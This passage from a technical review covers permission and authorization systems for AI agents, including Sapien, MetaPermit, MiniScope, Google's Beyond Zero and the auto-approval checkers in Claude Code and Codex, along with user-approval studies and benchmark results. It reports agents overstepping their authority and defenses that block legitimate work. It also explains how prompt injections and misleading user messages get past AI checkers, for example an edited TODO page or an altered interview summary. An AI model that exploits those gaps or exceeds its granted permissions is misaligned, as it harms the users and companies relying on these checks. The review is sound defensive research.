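Sapien, which researchers at Google developed, puts the order of actions and the results of earlier calls into the policy itself. The policy is a regular expression, a pattern that describes which sequences are acceptable. If a user asked an agent to refund order 2075 to the card that paid for it, the policy could look like this:

```
get_order(id="2075")@order .
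create_refund(order="2075",
              destination=PREDICATE(is_original_card),
              amount=PREDICATE(is_within_amount_paid))
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@order` saves the result of the lookup. The model also writes each predicate, a short Python function that compares an argument with the saved result. The agent cannot issue a refund before looking up the order, and the policy denies request B because the bank account is not the original card. If the user had asked only for "a refund", the model might have left out the card condition, so the company would still need its own refund rule.

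Sapien also lets a policy grow, but only where the user's request hands part of the task to a particular source. For the request "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", the first policy lets the agent only fetch that page. It also contains a gap, which the model fills with further rules after reading the page, without needing a person's approval. If an attacker has edited the page, the new rules will allow the attacker's tasks. Tiffany and colleagues accept this risk because the user chose to let the page define the work.

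Some conditions, such as whether an email accurately summarizes a document, are too vague to check with Python code. A Sapien policy can instead send another model a narrow yes-or-no question about the condition. If the model wrongly returns "yes", only that check fails, and the policy still limits the tools, their order and the recipients.

Tiffany and colleagues did not measure how often attackers could fool an agent. They assumed that an attacker already controlled it and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. For comparison, they had a model write a simple list of allowed tools for each task, in the style of Conseca. They used AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks and more than 600 tools:

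| Test | Attacks ruled out by a tool list | Attacks ruled out by Sapien | Tasks completed with Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 97 tasks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% | 1 to 5 fewer than with no policy |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% | 43 of 80 runs, against 45 with no policy |
| Toolathlon, 108 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% | Within 4% of the rate with no policy |

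Sapien's policies left 4.8 to 6.8 percent of the AgentDojo attacks possible. Progent had a 1.0 percent attack success rate, but some of those attacks failed because the agent ignored the malicious text, so the lower figure doesn't show that Progent is stronger than Sapien.

The gap between the tool list and Sapien is widest on Toolathlon because the attacks there use tools that the task itself needs. On both benchmarks, more than four fifths of the attacks that Sapien left possible depended on the meaning of the content. For example, one attacker wanted to change a job candidate's rejection to "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. The agent has to write that summary anyway, so a rule about the tool and the file name cannot prevent the change.

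The policy writer also made some policies too loose, limiting the agent to a directory when they could have named a single file. Others were too strict and blocked legitimate work because the model had to guess what the data looked like. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

Writing the policies also takes time. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. The relative delay was larger on AgentDojo's short tasks, which averaged 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 without a policy.

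### Fixed rules for a model's labels

MetaPermit uses one set of rules for every request. Before each call, a model answers five questions by choosing from fixed lists of labels:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the request clear, ambiguous or incomprehensible?
- Is the risk high or low?
- Does the tool fulfil the request directly, do necessary preparation, merely help, or have nothing to do with it?
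- Do the arguments fit the request?

An attribute-based policy engine then applies nine rules in order. For example, it denies a call if the tool or its arguments do not fit the request, or if the request is ambiguous and the risk is high. It allows a high-risk call only if the request is clear and the tool is directly relevant or necessary.

In an AgentDojo banking task, a user asks an agent to return a friend's overpayment for dinner, and a prompt injection tries to send money to another account. Both transfers use a payment tool that fits the request. But the model labels the attacker's account as an argument that does not fit, so the engine denies that transfer and allows the one to the friend.

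Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit with 7,545 attacks on each of two models. With Qwen3-235B, attack success fell from 26.5 percent to zero. With MiniMax-M2.7, which already resisted most attacks, it fell from 2.9 to 0.08 percent, and none of the attacks counted in that figure had led to a malicious call. The cost was much higher on AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks in which instructions from third parties may be useful. These are the percentages of tasks that the agents completed while under attack:

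| Tasks | MiniMax, no defense | MiniMax with MetaPermit | Qwen3, no defense | Qwen3 with MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn: shopping | 31.4 | 16.7 | 45.1 | 9.3 |
| AgentDyn: daily life | 54.8 | 35.6 | 61.0 | 14.8 |
| AgentDyn: GitHub | 54.5 | 29.7 | 69.1 | 19.2 |
| All tasks, including AgentDojo | 62.8 | 53.9 | 62.4 | 50.1 |

A likely reason is that MetaPermit tells its model to reject arguments that appear only in retrieved material unless the request requires them. Open-ended tasks often depend on such material, so a company that uses MetaPermit still has the problem of unplanned tasks.

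Fixed rules also did not make the decisions fully predictable. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 calls 20 times each. All five labels stayed the same in every run for only 6 percent of the calls. The final decision stayed the same for 42 percent, since different labels can lead to the same decision under the rules. When a model decided directly, the decision stayed the same for 32 percent.

Ma and colleagues write that retrieved text cannot affect the labels for whether the user wants an action and whether the request is clear. Yet in their test of an injection designed to change the labels, these two changed in the attacker's favor in 2.1 and 1.1 percent of calls. This may be because the model assigns all five labels together, with earlier tool results in its context. But MetaPermit allowed none of the 95 malicious calls in that test, because at least one other label always blocked them.

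### After a denial

An agent whose action is denied can try another action, ask the user or stop. Progent normally returns a message that gives the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments. Conseca also returns a reason, and the agent can then propose a new action or ask the user to confirm the old one. Sapien identifies the argument that failed and shows the agent the condition's code.

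Explaining a denial helps the agent recover. In 70 cases chosen because they involved denials, Ma and colleagues compared MetaPermit's full explanations with the bare message "Tool call denied" and with no message. Agents completed 60 percent of the tasks with full explanations, 53 percent with the bare message and 50 percent with no message.

Recovery also depends on whether the agent has another way to complete the task. On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84 percent of Sapien's denials within one retry. On AgentDojo, agents made an allowed call after only 17 of 54 denials, because most of the denials blocked the one action that the task required, such as changing a payment. If the rule against that action is mistaken, the agent cannot work around it, so someone has to correct the policy.

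An explanation could also help an attacker who controls the agent find a gap in the rules. Sapien's security figures reflect this risk because Tiffany and colleagues showed the policy to the model that searched for successful attacks.

### The smallest set of permissions for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) calculates permissions from the agent's plan instead of having a model write a policy. The agent submits a list of its planned calls. MiniScope finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers them and prompts the user to approve any the agent does not yet have. It then checks every call and keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent.

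Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately does not always work, because several scopes may allow the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 out of 37 methods. MiniScope therefore solves an optimization problem. Let *x*ₛ be 1 if it selects scope *s* and 0 if not, and let cost(*s*) be the number of methods that the scope allows:

minimize Σ cost(*s*) · *x*ₛ, so that at least one selected scope allows each call

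Suppose a plan has to read an event and a calendar's settings. An "events" scope allows 6 methods, a "settings" scope allows 5, and a "read-only" scope allows 9 and covers both calls. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call would add up to 11 methods, so MiniScope selects the read-only scope instead.

Zhu and colleagues applied this method to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested permissions covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough.

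But the plan comes from an agent that may have followed a prompt injection. If an email tells the agent to delete messages and the agent adds this to its plan, MiniScope will ask the user for permission to delete, and the user has to notice that something is wrong. MiniScope also does not protect against a harmful call within an approved scope, such as request B.

A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services, using tasks generated from the way each company groups its operations. About 30 percent of tasks in Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, had two or more sufficient sets of permissions that could not be reduced further, none of which contained another. The figure for Google was 3.2 percent.

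For instance, an agent can read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, with either of two scopes. One covers 286 methods but allows changes to data, while the other is read-only but covers 565 methods across more services. By default, MiniScope would favor the scope with fewer methods, but a company worried about losing data might prefer the read-only one. Zhu and colleagues let developers change how MiniScope ranks scopes, so somebody has to write that rule too.

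### Choosing the plan

Even a perfect calculation of the permissions one plan needs can give an agent more authority than the task requires. Suppose the agent in Zhou and Zhang's report-writing example can produce a good enough report either by processing the approved records locally or by sending a larger dataset to a hosted service. The second plan may need every permission for the hosted service, even though the agent could complete the task without any of them.

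Zhou and Zhang therefore want permissions to influence the choice of plan. Let Π_q(*g*) be the set of plans that achieve goal *g* with at least quality *q*, let *A*(*π*) be the permissions that plan *π* requires, and let *G* be the permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for a plan

*π* ∈ Π_q(*g*) such that *A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*

For the report, the sets might be:

- *G* = {read approved records, share the draft with a reviewer, send the report to the recipient}
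- *A*(local) = {read approved records, share the draft with a reviewer, send the report to the recipient}
- *A*(hosted) = {read the larger dataset, send data to the hosted service, share the draft with a reviewer, send the report to the recipient}

The local plan meets the condition, but the hosted plan does not because its first two permissions are outside the grant. If the agent submitted only the hosted plan to MiniScope, the user would receive a request for those permissions and might never learn that the local plan existed.

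When the grant is broad, more than one plan can meet the condition. If the user had already allowed the hosted service, for example, both plans would qualify, and the agent would still have to compare how much data each one exposes, what it costs and how much effort it requires from the user. Sometimes neither plan is clearly safer, as when one reads sensitive local files and the other sends less sensitive data to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang suggest showing the user both plans and what each would expose.

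If no plan fits the grant, the agent can request a specific addition, offer a more limited report or ask the user to clarify the task. It may also have to look at some data before it can tell which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang propose authorizing this exploration in stages, so that the agent first gets limited permission to explore and needs separate approval for anything beyond the grant. For the TODO request, the agent could open the one email, work out what the tasks require and only then ask for access to Slack.

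## When should a model or a person decide?

If the agent asks for access to Slack for a task nobody foresaw, no fixed rule covers the request. A language model could judge it in context, or the system could ask a person. Google has published a plan that gives models a large part in these decisions, and the makers of coding agents have released figures on how well models and people make them.

### Google's Beyond Zero

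*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a successor to BeyondCorp, Google's zero trust system. BeyondCorp mainly decided whether a person on a particular device could use an application. The new system decides whether a person or an agent may perform one action on one resource, such as reading a single document. It makes the same decision whether the request comes through a web page, an API or MCP.

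The design has two layers. Static rules form a "floor" that always applies. The layer above it is a reasoning engine, a hierarchy of AI systems that becomes active when an action is risky or departs from normal behavior.

Running a model on each of thousands of requests per second would delay people's work, so Google does most of the reasoning in advance. AI systems convert personnel records, project assignments and documents into stored attributes, such as a person's job and team, the human in charge of an agent, the sensitivity of a document, and the customers an employee is currently assigned to. When a request arrives, the fast part of the engine applies attribute-based rules to these stored values. A slower part examines longer stretches of activity and might detect an employee opening 500 percent more files than colleagues. Its conclusions become attributes for later decisions.

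The engine can allow an action, deny it or issue a challenge. A challenge requires more evidence, such as a written justification, a touch of a security key, a manager's approval or a selfie. If the risk seems serious, the system can impose a containment, which revokes some or all of the person's or agent's access. Passing a challenge lifts some containments, but others last until the security team has investigated, which may involve interviewing the employee and a manager.

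### The SalesGenie example

Valente and Zalewski illustrate the design with SalesGenie, an internal agent that is allowed to read sales reports. When an employee prompts it, the agent tries to open a highly sensitive strategic planning document in Google Drive. BeyondCorp would allow this because the employee and the agent both have valid certificates and permission to read sales reports.

Beyond Zero also considers the employee's work and the document. The employee handles only financial services accounts in the Northeast and has recently tried to open other material unrelated to that work. The document is Highly Confidential, and normally only the strategy and finance teams use it. A policy requires a matching work assignment for Highly Confidential data. The employee has none, so the system issues two challenges. The employee must confirm that the agent's request was intended, then get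 approval from the team that owns the document.

The first challenge can expose an agent acting on a prompt injection, but a dishonest employee would confirm the request, so the second challenge covers that case. In the example, the employee fails the challenges, a slower analysis finds signs of attempted data theft, and the system contains the employee. Valente and Zalewski expect software to make the vast majority of containment decisions without human review.

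The paper describes a design and does not report how often the engine challenges honest employees, misses thefts or contains the wrong person. Google's announcement, *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026), reports that early internal deployments improved the detection of access abuse, but gives no figures. Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva quoted in InfoQ's *Beyond Zero*, calls the paper "aspirational" and notes that Google has not built all the components.

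### Can a model's judgment be access control?

Valente and Zalewski argue that static policies cannot keep up with changes in a modern company, and that context can show when a permitted action is out of place. SalesGenie had permission to use Drive, and nobody had written a rule about regional sales staff and strategy documents. A company could easily write that rule afterward, but it cannot write one for every combination of job and document.

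Critics object that access control should give the same answer every time. InfoQ reports that practitioners consider probabilistic decisions harder to predict, test and audit, and Fatmi wants a canonical form for the same reason. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one product's checker, given the same 24 forbidden actions three times, approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

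The objection applies less to Beyond Zero's fast decisions. Once a model has stored the attribute "Highly Confidential", an ordinary rule uses it and gives the same answer each time, and an auditor can look up the value. But if the model had misclassified the planning document as a routine sales report, the rule would not have required a work assignment. A model error can therefore weaken the floor as well as the layer above it.

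Silverlock raises a different problem, that an attacker can influence the text a model uses to infer intent. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output or the agent's own comments. Instructions injected into a web page therefore can't reach the model directly, and the agent's comments can't sway its decision.

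This protection depends on the user's messages being genuine. In tests for *Ajar* (2026), a study of defenses for agents, auto mode allowed every call when the user's message contained the instruction to make it. When one agent delegates to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so Anthropic also runs the check at the moment of delegation.

Hiding the tools' output also removes facts the checker needs. When an agent cancels a computing job by its number, an earlier tool result may be the only record of whose job it is. Yang and colleagues found that checkers given explicit rules but no tool output approved 60 percent of forbidden job cancellations, compared with 4 percent when they were also given the output. The researchers put no injected text in that output, so the test does not measure the danger that such text would add. The surrounding software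 is a safer source, since it can look up facts itself. Anthropic has since given its checker the repository's visibility and state from such lookups.

### When the model can only tighten

The two sides are closer than they appear if the model can restrict what the rules allow but never extend it. With the answers ordered deny < challenge < allow, the combined decision on a request *q* is:

decision(*q*) = min(rules(*q*), model(*q*))

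For request B, the refund to a bank account from a customer's email, the rules return deny. Even if the email leads the model to classify the refund as legitimate, the minimum is still deny. For SalesGenie, the rules might allow the read and the model might return challenge, so the employee has to answer. This arrangement protects security better than productivity, because a wrong allow from the model gives the same result as rules alone, while a wrong deny blocks legitimate work.

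Silverlock considers Beyond Zero compatible with the Agent Access Model for a similar reason, since that model's ceiling limits what the reasoning engine has to judge. However, Valente and Zalewski do not always treat static rules as a minimum. They foresee an engine that skips security-key checks when a familiar person logs in at the usual time and place, which would loosen any static rule that requires the key.

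Coding agents give a model more power than this formula does. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs most commands in a sandbox and must request approval to act outside it. With *Auto-review*, a second model answers these requests instead of the user. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The second model can't approve actions the rules forbid outright, but when the rules return "ask", its approval is enough for the action to run.

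### How often models are wrong

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes typical use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

Anthropic published a second set of results in August 2026, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The companies and Yang and colleagues used different tests, so the figures do not rank the products:

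| Source and date | Product and test | Bad actions approved | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by March 2026 | Claude Code: 52 real cases of an agent overstepping; 10,000 ordinary calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, by March 2026 | Claude Code: 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 5.7% | Not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Codex: synthetic cases of an agent overstepping | 9.7% | Not reported |
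| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Codex: synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Claude Code: dangerous commands from a study with 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | Claude Code: 128 ambiguous tasks | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | Codex: the same tasks | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | Qwen Code: the same tasks | 80% | 31% |

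The rates in the last three rows are much higher because the requests left out the limits that made some actions forbidden. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old files from a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. No checker could have applied these rules without asking about them. Stronger models did not improve the results for Codex or Qwen Code.

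Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating whose files, jobs or services the agent could change, and in which part of the system. The checkers now approved 8 to 26 percent of the same forbidden actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated all the tasks with this sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than a real user's would be. Even so, the result suggests that a company gains more from stating the limits of a task than from buying a better model to infer them.

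Anthropic found a related weakness in its own cases. In most of the misses it examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as approval. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has not approved overwriting the history of a shared code repository.

### Approval fatigue

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users to approve most commands. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93 percent by March 2026 and 97 percent in August. The high rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they did object when a question seemed worth reading.

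To test how closely people pay attention to permission prompts, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. Once per session, the software replaced an ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

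Anthropic published this study to support making auto mode the default. The testers were not protecting their own code, so people with more to lose might do better. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which favors the model. The study shows that a model detects obvious danger more reliably than a bored person does, but not that it is better at identifying what a user wanted.

Field data from code review supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents submitted to public projects. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. The agents' code may have improved in the meantime, so the reviewers may have been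 partly right to relax.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to run without asking. Silverlock compares this to User Account Control in Windows, which asked for confirmation so often that people stopped reading the prompts.

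Fewer prompts do not guarantee better answers, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions, went beyond the assigned tasks. One group had to allow or deny every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged, including all seven that overstepped. A third group first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

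| | Prompts per person | Overstepping actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model chooses what to ask | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and then approved most of the actions it was asked about. Fatigue can't fully explain these approvals, because eighteen actions are too few to tire anyone. Some participants may also have chosen "ask" as a precaution. But in the second group, the model flagged every questionable action and people still approved nearly half of them.

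Software that learns from past approvals could make this worse. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may have clicked yes because they were tired. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, because a user who refuses one command may otherwise be asked to approve a similar one.

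### What the request should show

A person can't judge an action from a prompt that omits its effects. In 31 of the 290 file reports, the prompt showed a command from which the user could learn little about what would happen. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` is approving whatever the file contains.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a command in a sandbox and reports what changed before asking for approval. In one case, a user asked an agent to deploy a project with a supplied tool, and the report showed that the tool also replaced the project's source code with a comment. In another, the requested command also deleted three tables, shrinking the database from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. A trial run works for files and databases, but a company can't send a trial payment to a real bank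 account.

Sometimes the harm comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. A prompt injection leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look correct.

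They tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged six harmless and six harmful requests:

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
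| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version, the request quoted the user's original restriction, named the exact file and recipient, and stated that the file came from raw invoice rows, with links to the supporting log entries. These facts came from software that recorded the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account.

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect was uncertain, because the adjusted estimate ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. Half the requests were harmful, which would keep people alert, but in ordinary work almost all requests are harmless, and people may stop reading even a good summary.

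### Reversibility and value

If people can't review every action, a company has to choose which ones they review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order of checks, in which the system applies deny rules, then allow rules, and sends any remaining actions to a person. The paper sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do.

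A simple calculation shows why both matter. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss that nobody could reverse, *r* the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of the reviewer's time. Leaving aside good actions that the reviewer refuses by mistake, asking is worthwhile if

*p* · *r* · *L* > *c*

Suppose one refund in 1,000 is wrong, and reviewing a refund takes half a minute of an employee's time, which costs 30 cents. If reviewers catch 13.6 percent of wrong actions, as Anthropic's testers did, asking about a $4,000 refund saves an average of 54 cents, more than the review costs. Asking about a $40 refund saves about half a cent. If reviewers have already seen 50 prompts and catch only 5 percent, asking about the $4,000 refund saves 20 cents, less than the review costs. Unnecessary questions therefore reduce the value of asking about large refunds.

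For actions that can be undone, having a person watch the agent and interrupt it when needed may work better than asking them to approve each action. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, from The Decoder, reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. This is a reasonable way to supervise edits to a file with a saved history, but interrupting an agent cannot undo an email it has already sent.

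Whether an action is reversible can depend on circumstances. The command `git reset --hard` destroys uncommitted changes in a code repository, but does little harm if there are none. Claude Code's checker therefore inspects the repository's state before deciding.

Low risk also should not be treated as permission. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests with explicit limits, Codex's reviewer rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorized but only medium in risk, and it approved 16 of them. In 15 of those cases, its explanation described the action as reversible or small. A safer system would first check whether the action is within the agent's authority, then use risk only to decide whether an authorized action also needs a person's approval.

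For the refund agent, the payment rule can allow request A and deny request B without human review. A person is useful for exceptions, such as when a customer has closed the original card. The approval request should show the order, the amount, the new account and the source of its number, and should state that the company may be unable to recover the money. Silverlock adds that an approval should cover one fixed resource and expire. If the company also requires approval above $500, the limit must apply to the running total.

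## What have experiments measured?

A check on an agent's actions can fail by allowing an unauthorized action or by blocking a legitimate one. The rate of successful attacks therefore means little without a measure of the legitimate work agents completed, since a system that denied every request would stop every attack but also prevent any work from getting done.

### The Open Agent Passport

Uchi Uchibeke's *Before the Tool Call* reports on a public contest in which players tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. The contest had five levels, with a $5,000 prize for beating the hardest. Whenever the agent's model called the transfer tool, a policy engine checked the call against a signed "Open Agent Passport", which lists the agent's permitted actions and their limits, such as the maximum amount and the allowed recipients. By March 2026, the engine had made 4,437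 decisions in 1,151 sessions.

| | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Any merchant, high limits | No permitted actions, $0 limit |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the policy engine | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful attacks | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

Both levels used the same model and policy engine. The study therefore compares a loose policy with a strict one, rather than action-level authorization with RBAC or with no check. At the easiest level, the engine denied only 5 of 586 calls because the policy allowed almost everything. In about 200 other attempts, the model never called the transfer tool.

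Uchibeke describes the strict policy as having "zero capabilities", which means the engine would also have denied legitimate transfers. Another passage describes the same policy as allowing transfers to listed recipients within set limits, so it is unclear whether the agent could do any useful work. The contest included no legitimate requests, so it could not measure the rate of false denials. Players also chose which levels to attempt, so the two groups may have differed in skill. Uchibeke founded the company that runs the contest and develops the system.

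Of 2,419 denials across all levels, 1,453 (60 percent) happened because the passport did not include the requested type of action. Plain RBAC would also have denied those calls, since the agent's role would have lacked the permission. Another 412 denials concerned a forbidden merchant, which the engine could detect only by reading the call's arguments.

### What zero in 879 means

A run of 879 failures does not prove that the true success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all 879 fail is (1 − *p*)⁸⁷⁹. The largest *p* that still gives such a run a 5 percent chance is

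*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/879) ≈ 0.0034

At the 95 percent confidence level, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.34 percent. At that upper limit, about 34 of every 10,000 such attempts against an agent would succeed.

The attempts were probably not independent, because one player may try the same trick many times. If the 879 attempts were only as informative as 100 independent ones, the limit would rise to about 3 percent. The limit also applies only to attackers like these players, who mostly relied on persuasion.

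Persuasion cannot change a fixed rule, so if the policy really allowed nothing, a successful attack would have required a bug in the engine or a way around it. The contest is fairly good evidence that players of this kind found neither.

### How to read a delay

The median decision took 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests, and 99 percent took no more than 77 milliseconds. These times cover the work on the company's servers but not the time the request took to reach them. Evaluating the policy took about 15 milliseconds, and the rest was spent looking up the passport, signing the decision and handling the web request. A version that ran on the agent's own machine was slower, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because each check started a separate Python process.

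A latency figure describes one implementation, and Shaw's tests showed that latency also varies with where the check is placed. The total delay for a task is what matters to a user. At 53 milliseconds per call, fifty calls add less than three seconds, far less than a single human approval took in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. A company comparing products should ask whether the published time includes network delay and fetching records, and how long the slowest 1 percent of decisions take.

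### Hiding the forbidden tools

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested whether models stay within their permissions when they can see tools they are not supposed to use. Each of 200 tasks tempted an agent to use a tool from another area of work. In one, a person claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and process an urgent refund of $5,000. The model saw between 71 and 182 tools and had to choose one, so it could not refuse. These are the percentages of tasks in which it chose a forbidden tool:

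| Model | All tools visible, no guidance | All tools visible, with a written list of allowed tools | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5 | 37.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5 | 11.5 | 0 |

The first column is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody had told the models which tools were off limits. Choosing the refund tool for a refund request was a natural response. Only the second column tests written instructions. These failed at least occasionally with every model, and Uppala found no reliable link between a model's general ability and its compliance.

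The zeros in the last column follow from the design. A proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it, then checked each call in case the model named a hidden tool anyway. Any model would have scored zero as long as the proxy worked and every call passed through it.

The zeros also do not cover harmful use of permitted tools, because Uppala counted a violation only when a model chose a tool from a forbidden category. If the refund agent may use the refund tool, requests A and B both count as authorized. The proxy uses the agent's role to decide which categories of tools to show and ignores the call's arguments. Uppala calls this attribute-based access control, but it works much like plain RBAC.

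In a second test, Uppala gave the models 100 requests that no permitted tool could fulfill and let them decline. With the forbidden tools hidden, Llama still called a tool in 71 percent of cases, Qwen in 14 percent and Claude Haiku in 1 percent. Uppala does not report whether those calls would have done harm.

Compared with showing every tool, hiding forbidden tools raised Llama's success on 140 legitimate requests from 73.6 to 82.1 percent but lowered Qwen's from 59.3 to 48.6 percent. The proxy denied no authorized calls, so these changes came from how the models responded to a different list of tools.

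### Tasks that change along the way

Unlike the previous two studies, *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares several defenses, testing ten on 60 tasks and 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to change its plan as it works, compared with only 6 of 97 in the older AgentDojo benchmark. For example, a bank may refuse a payment above $500 until the agent enters a code that has just arrived by email. The agent also has to follow some of the instructions it finds in emails and on web pages.

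The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack and the percentage of attacks that succeeded, for an older and a newer model:

| Defense | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attacks succeeded | Claude Sonnet 4.5: tasks completed | Claude Sonnet 4.5: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 37.8 | 71.7 | 0.9 |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 55.0 | 27.6 | 68.3 | 0.4 |
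| PIGuard (filters out suspicious text) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Tool Filter (selects tools at the start) | 8.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Progent (rules for each call) | 6.7 | 1.7 | 16.7 | 0.2 |
| DRIFT (a plan with limits, revised during the task) | 30.0 | 0.8 | 28.3 | 0.2 |
| CaMeL (a fixed program) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Progent and DRIFT, which check individual calls, stopped nearly all the attacks on GPT-4o. But with Progent the agent completed only 4 of the 60 tasks, although Progent had reduced task completion only slightly on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues found that Progent's rules became less accurate when there were more tools to choose from, and that the errors built up during long tasks until Progent blocked almost every useful tool. Tool Filter removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the user's request but were needed later. CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed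 none of the tasks with it.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show why a defense should be compared with the unprotected model. Progent reduced successful attacks by only 0.7 percentage points, and it reduced completed tasks by 55 points. The small drop in attacks doesn't mean newer models can do without authorization, because this test used a well-known attack text that, according to Li and colleagues, developers have probably trained newer models to resist. When the researchers wrote attacks for these scenarios, 3.0 percent succeeded against the unprotected model. AgentDyn tests only prompt injection, not requests from users for things they are not allowed to have.

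The researchers told the agents to finish their tasks without asking for confirmation so that the agents would not halt. The test therefore does not show how much work a system could recover if a person could grant a missing permission. The benchmark is also only partly independent, because its lead author, Hao Li, also led the development of DRIFT and PIGuard, though not of Progent or CaMeL.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

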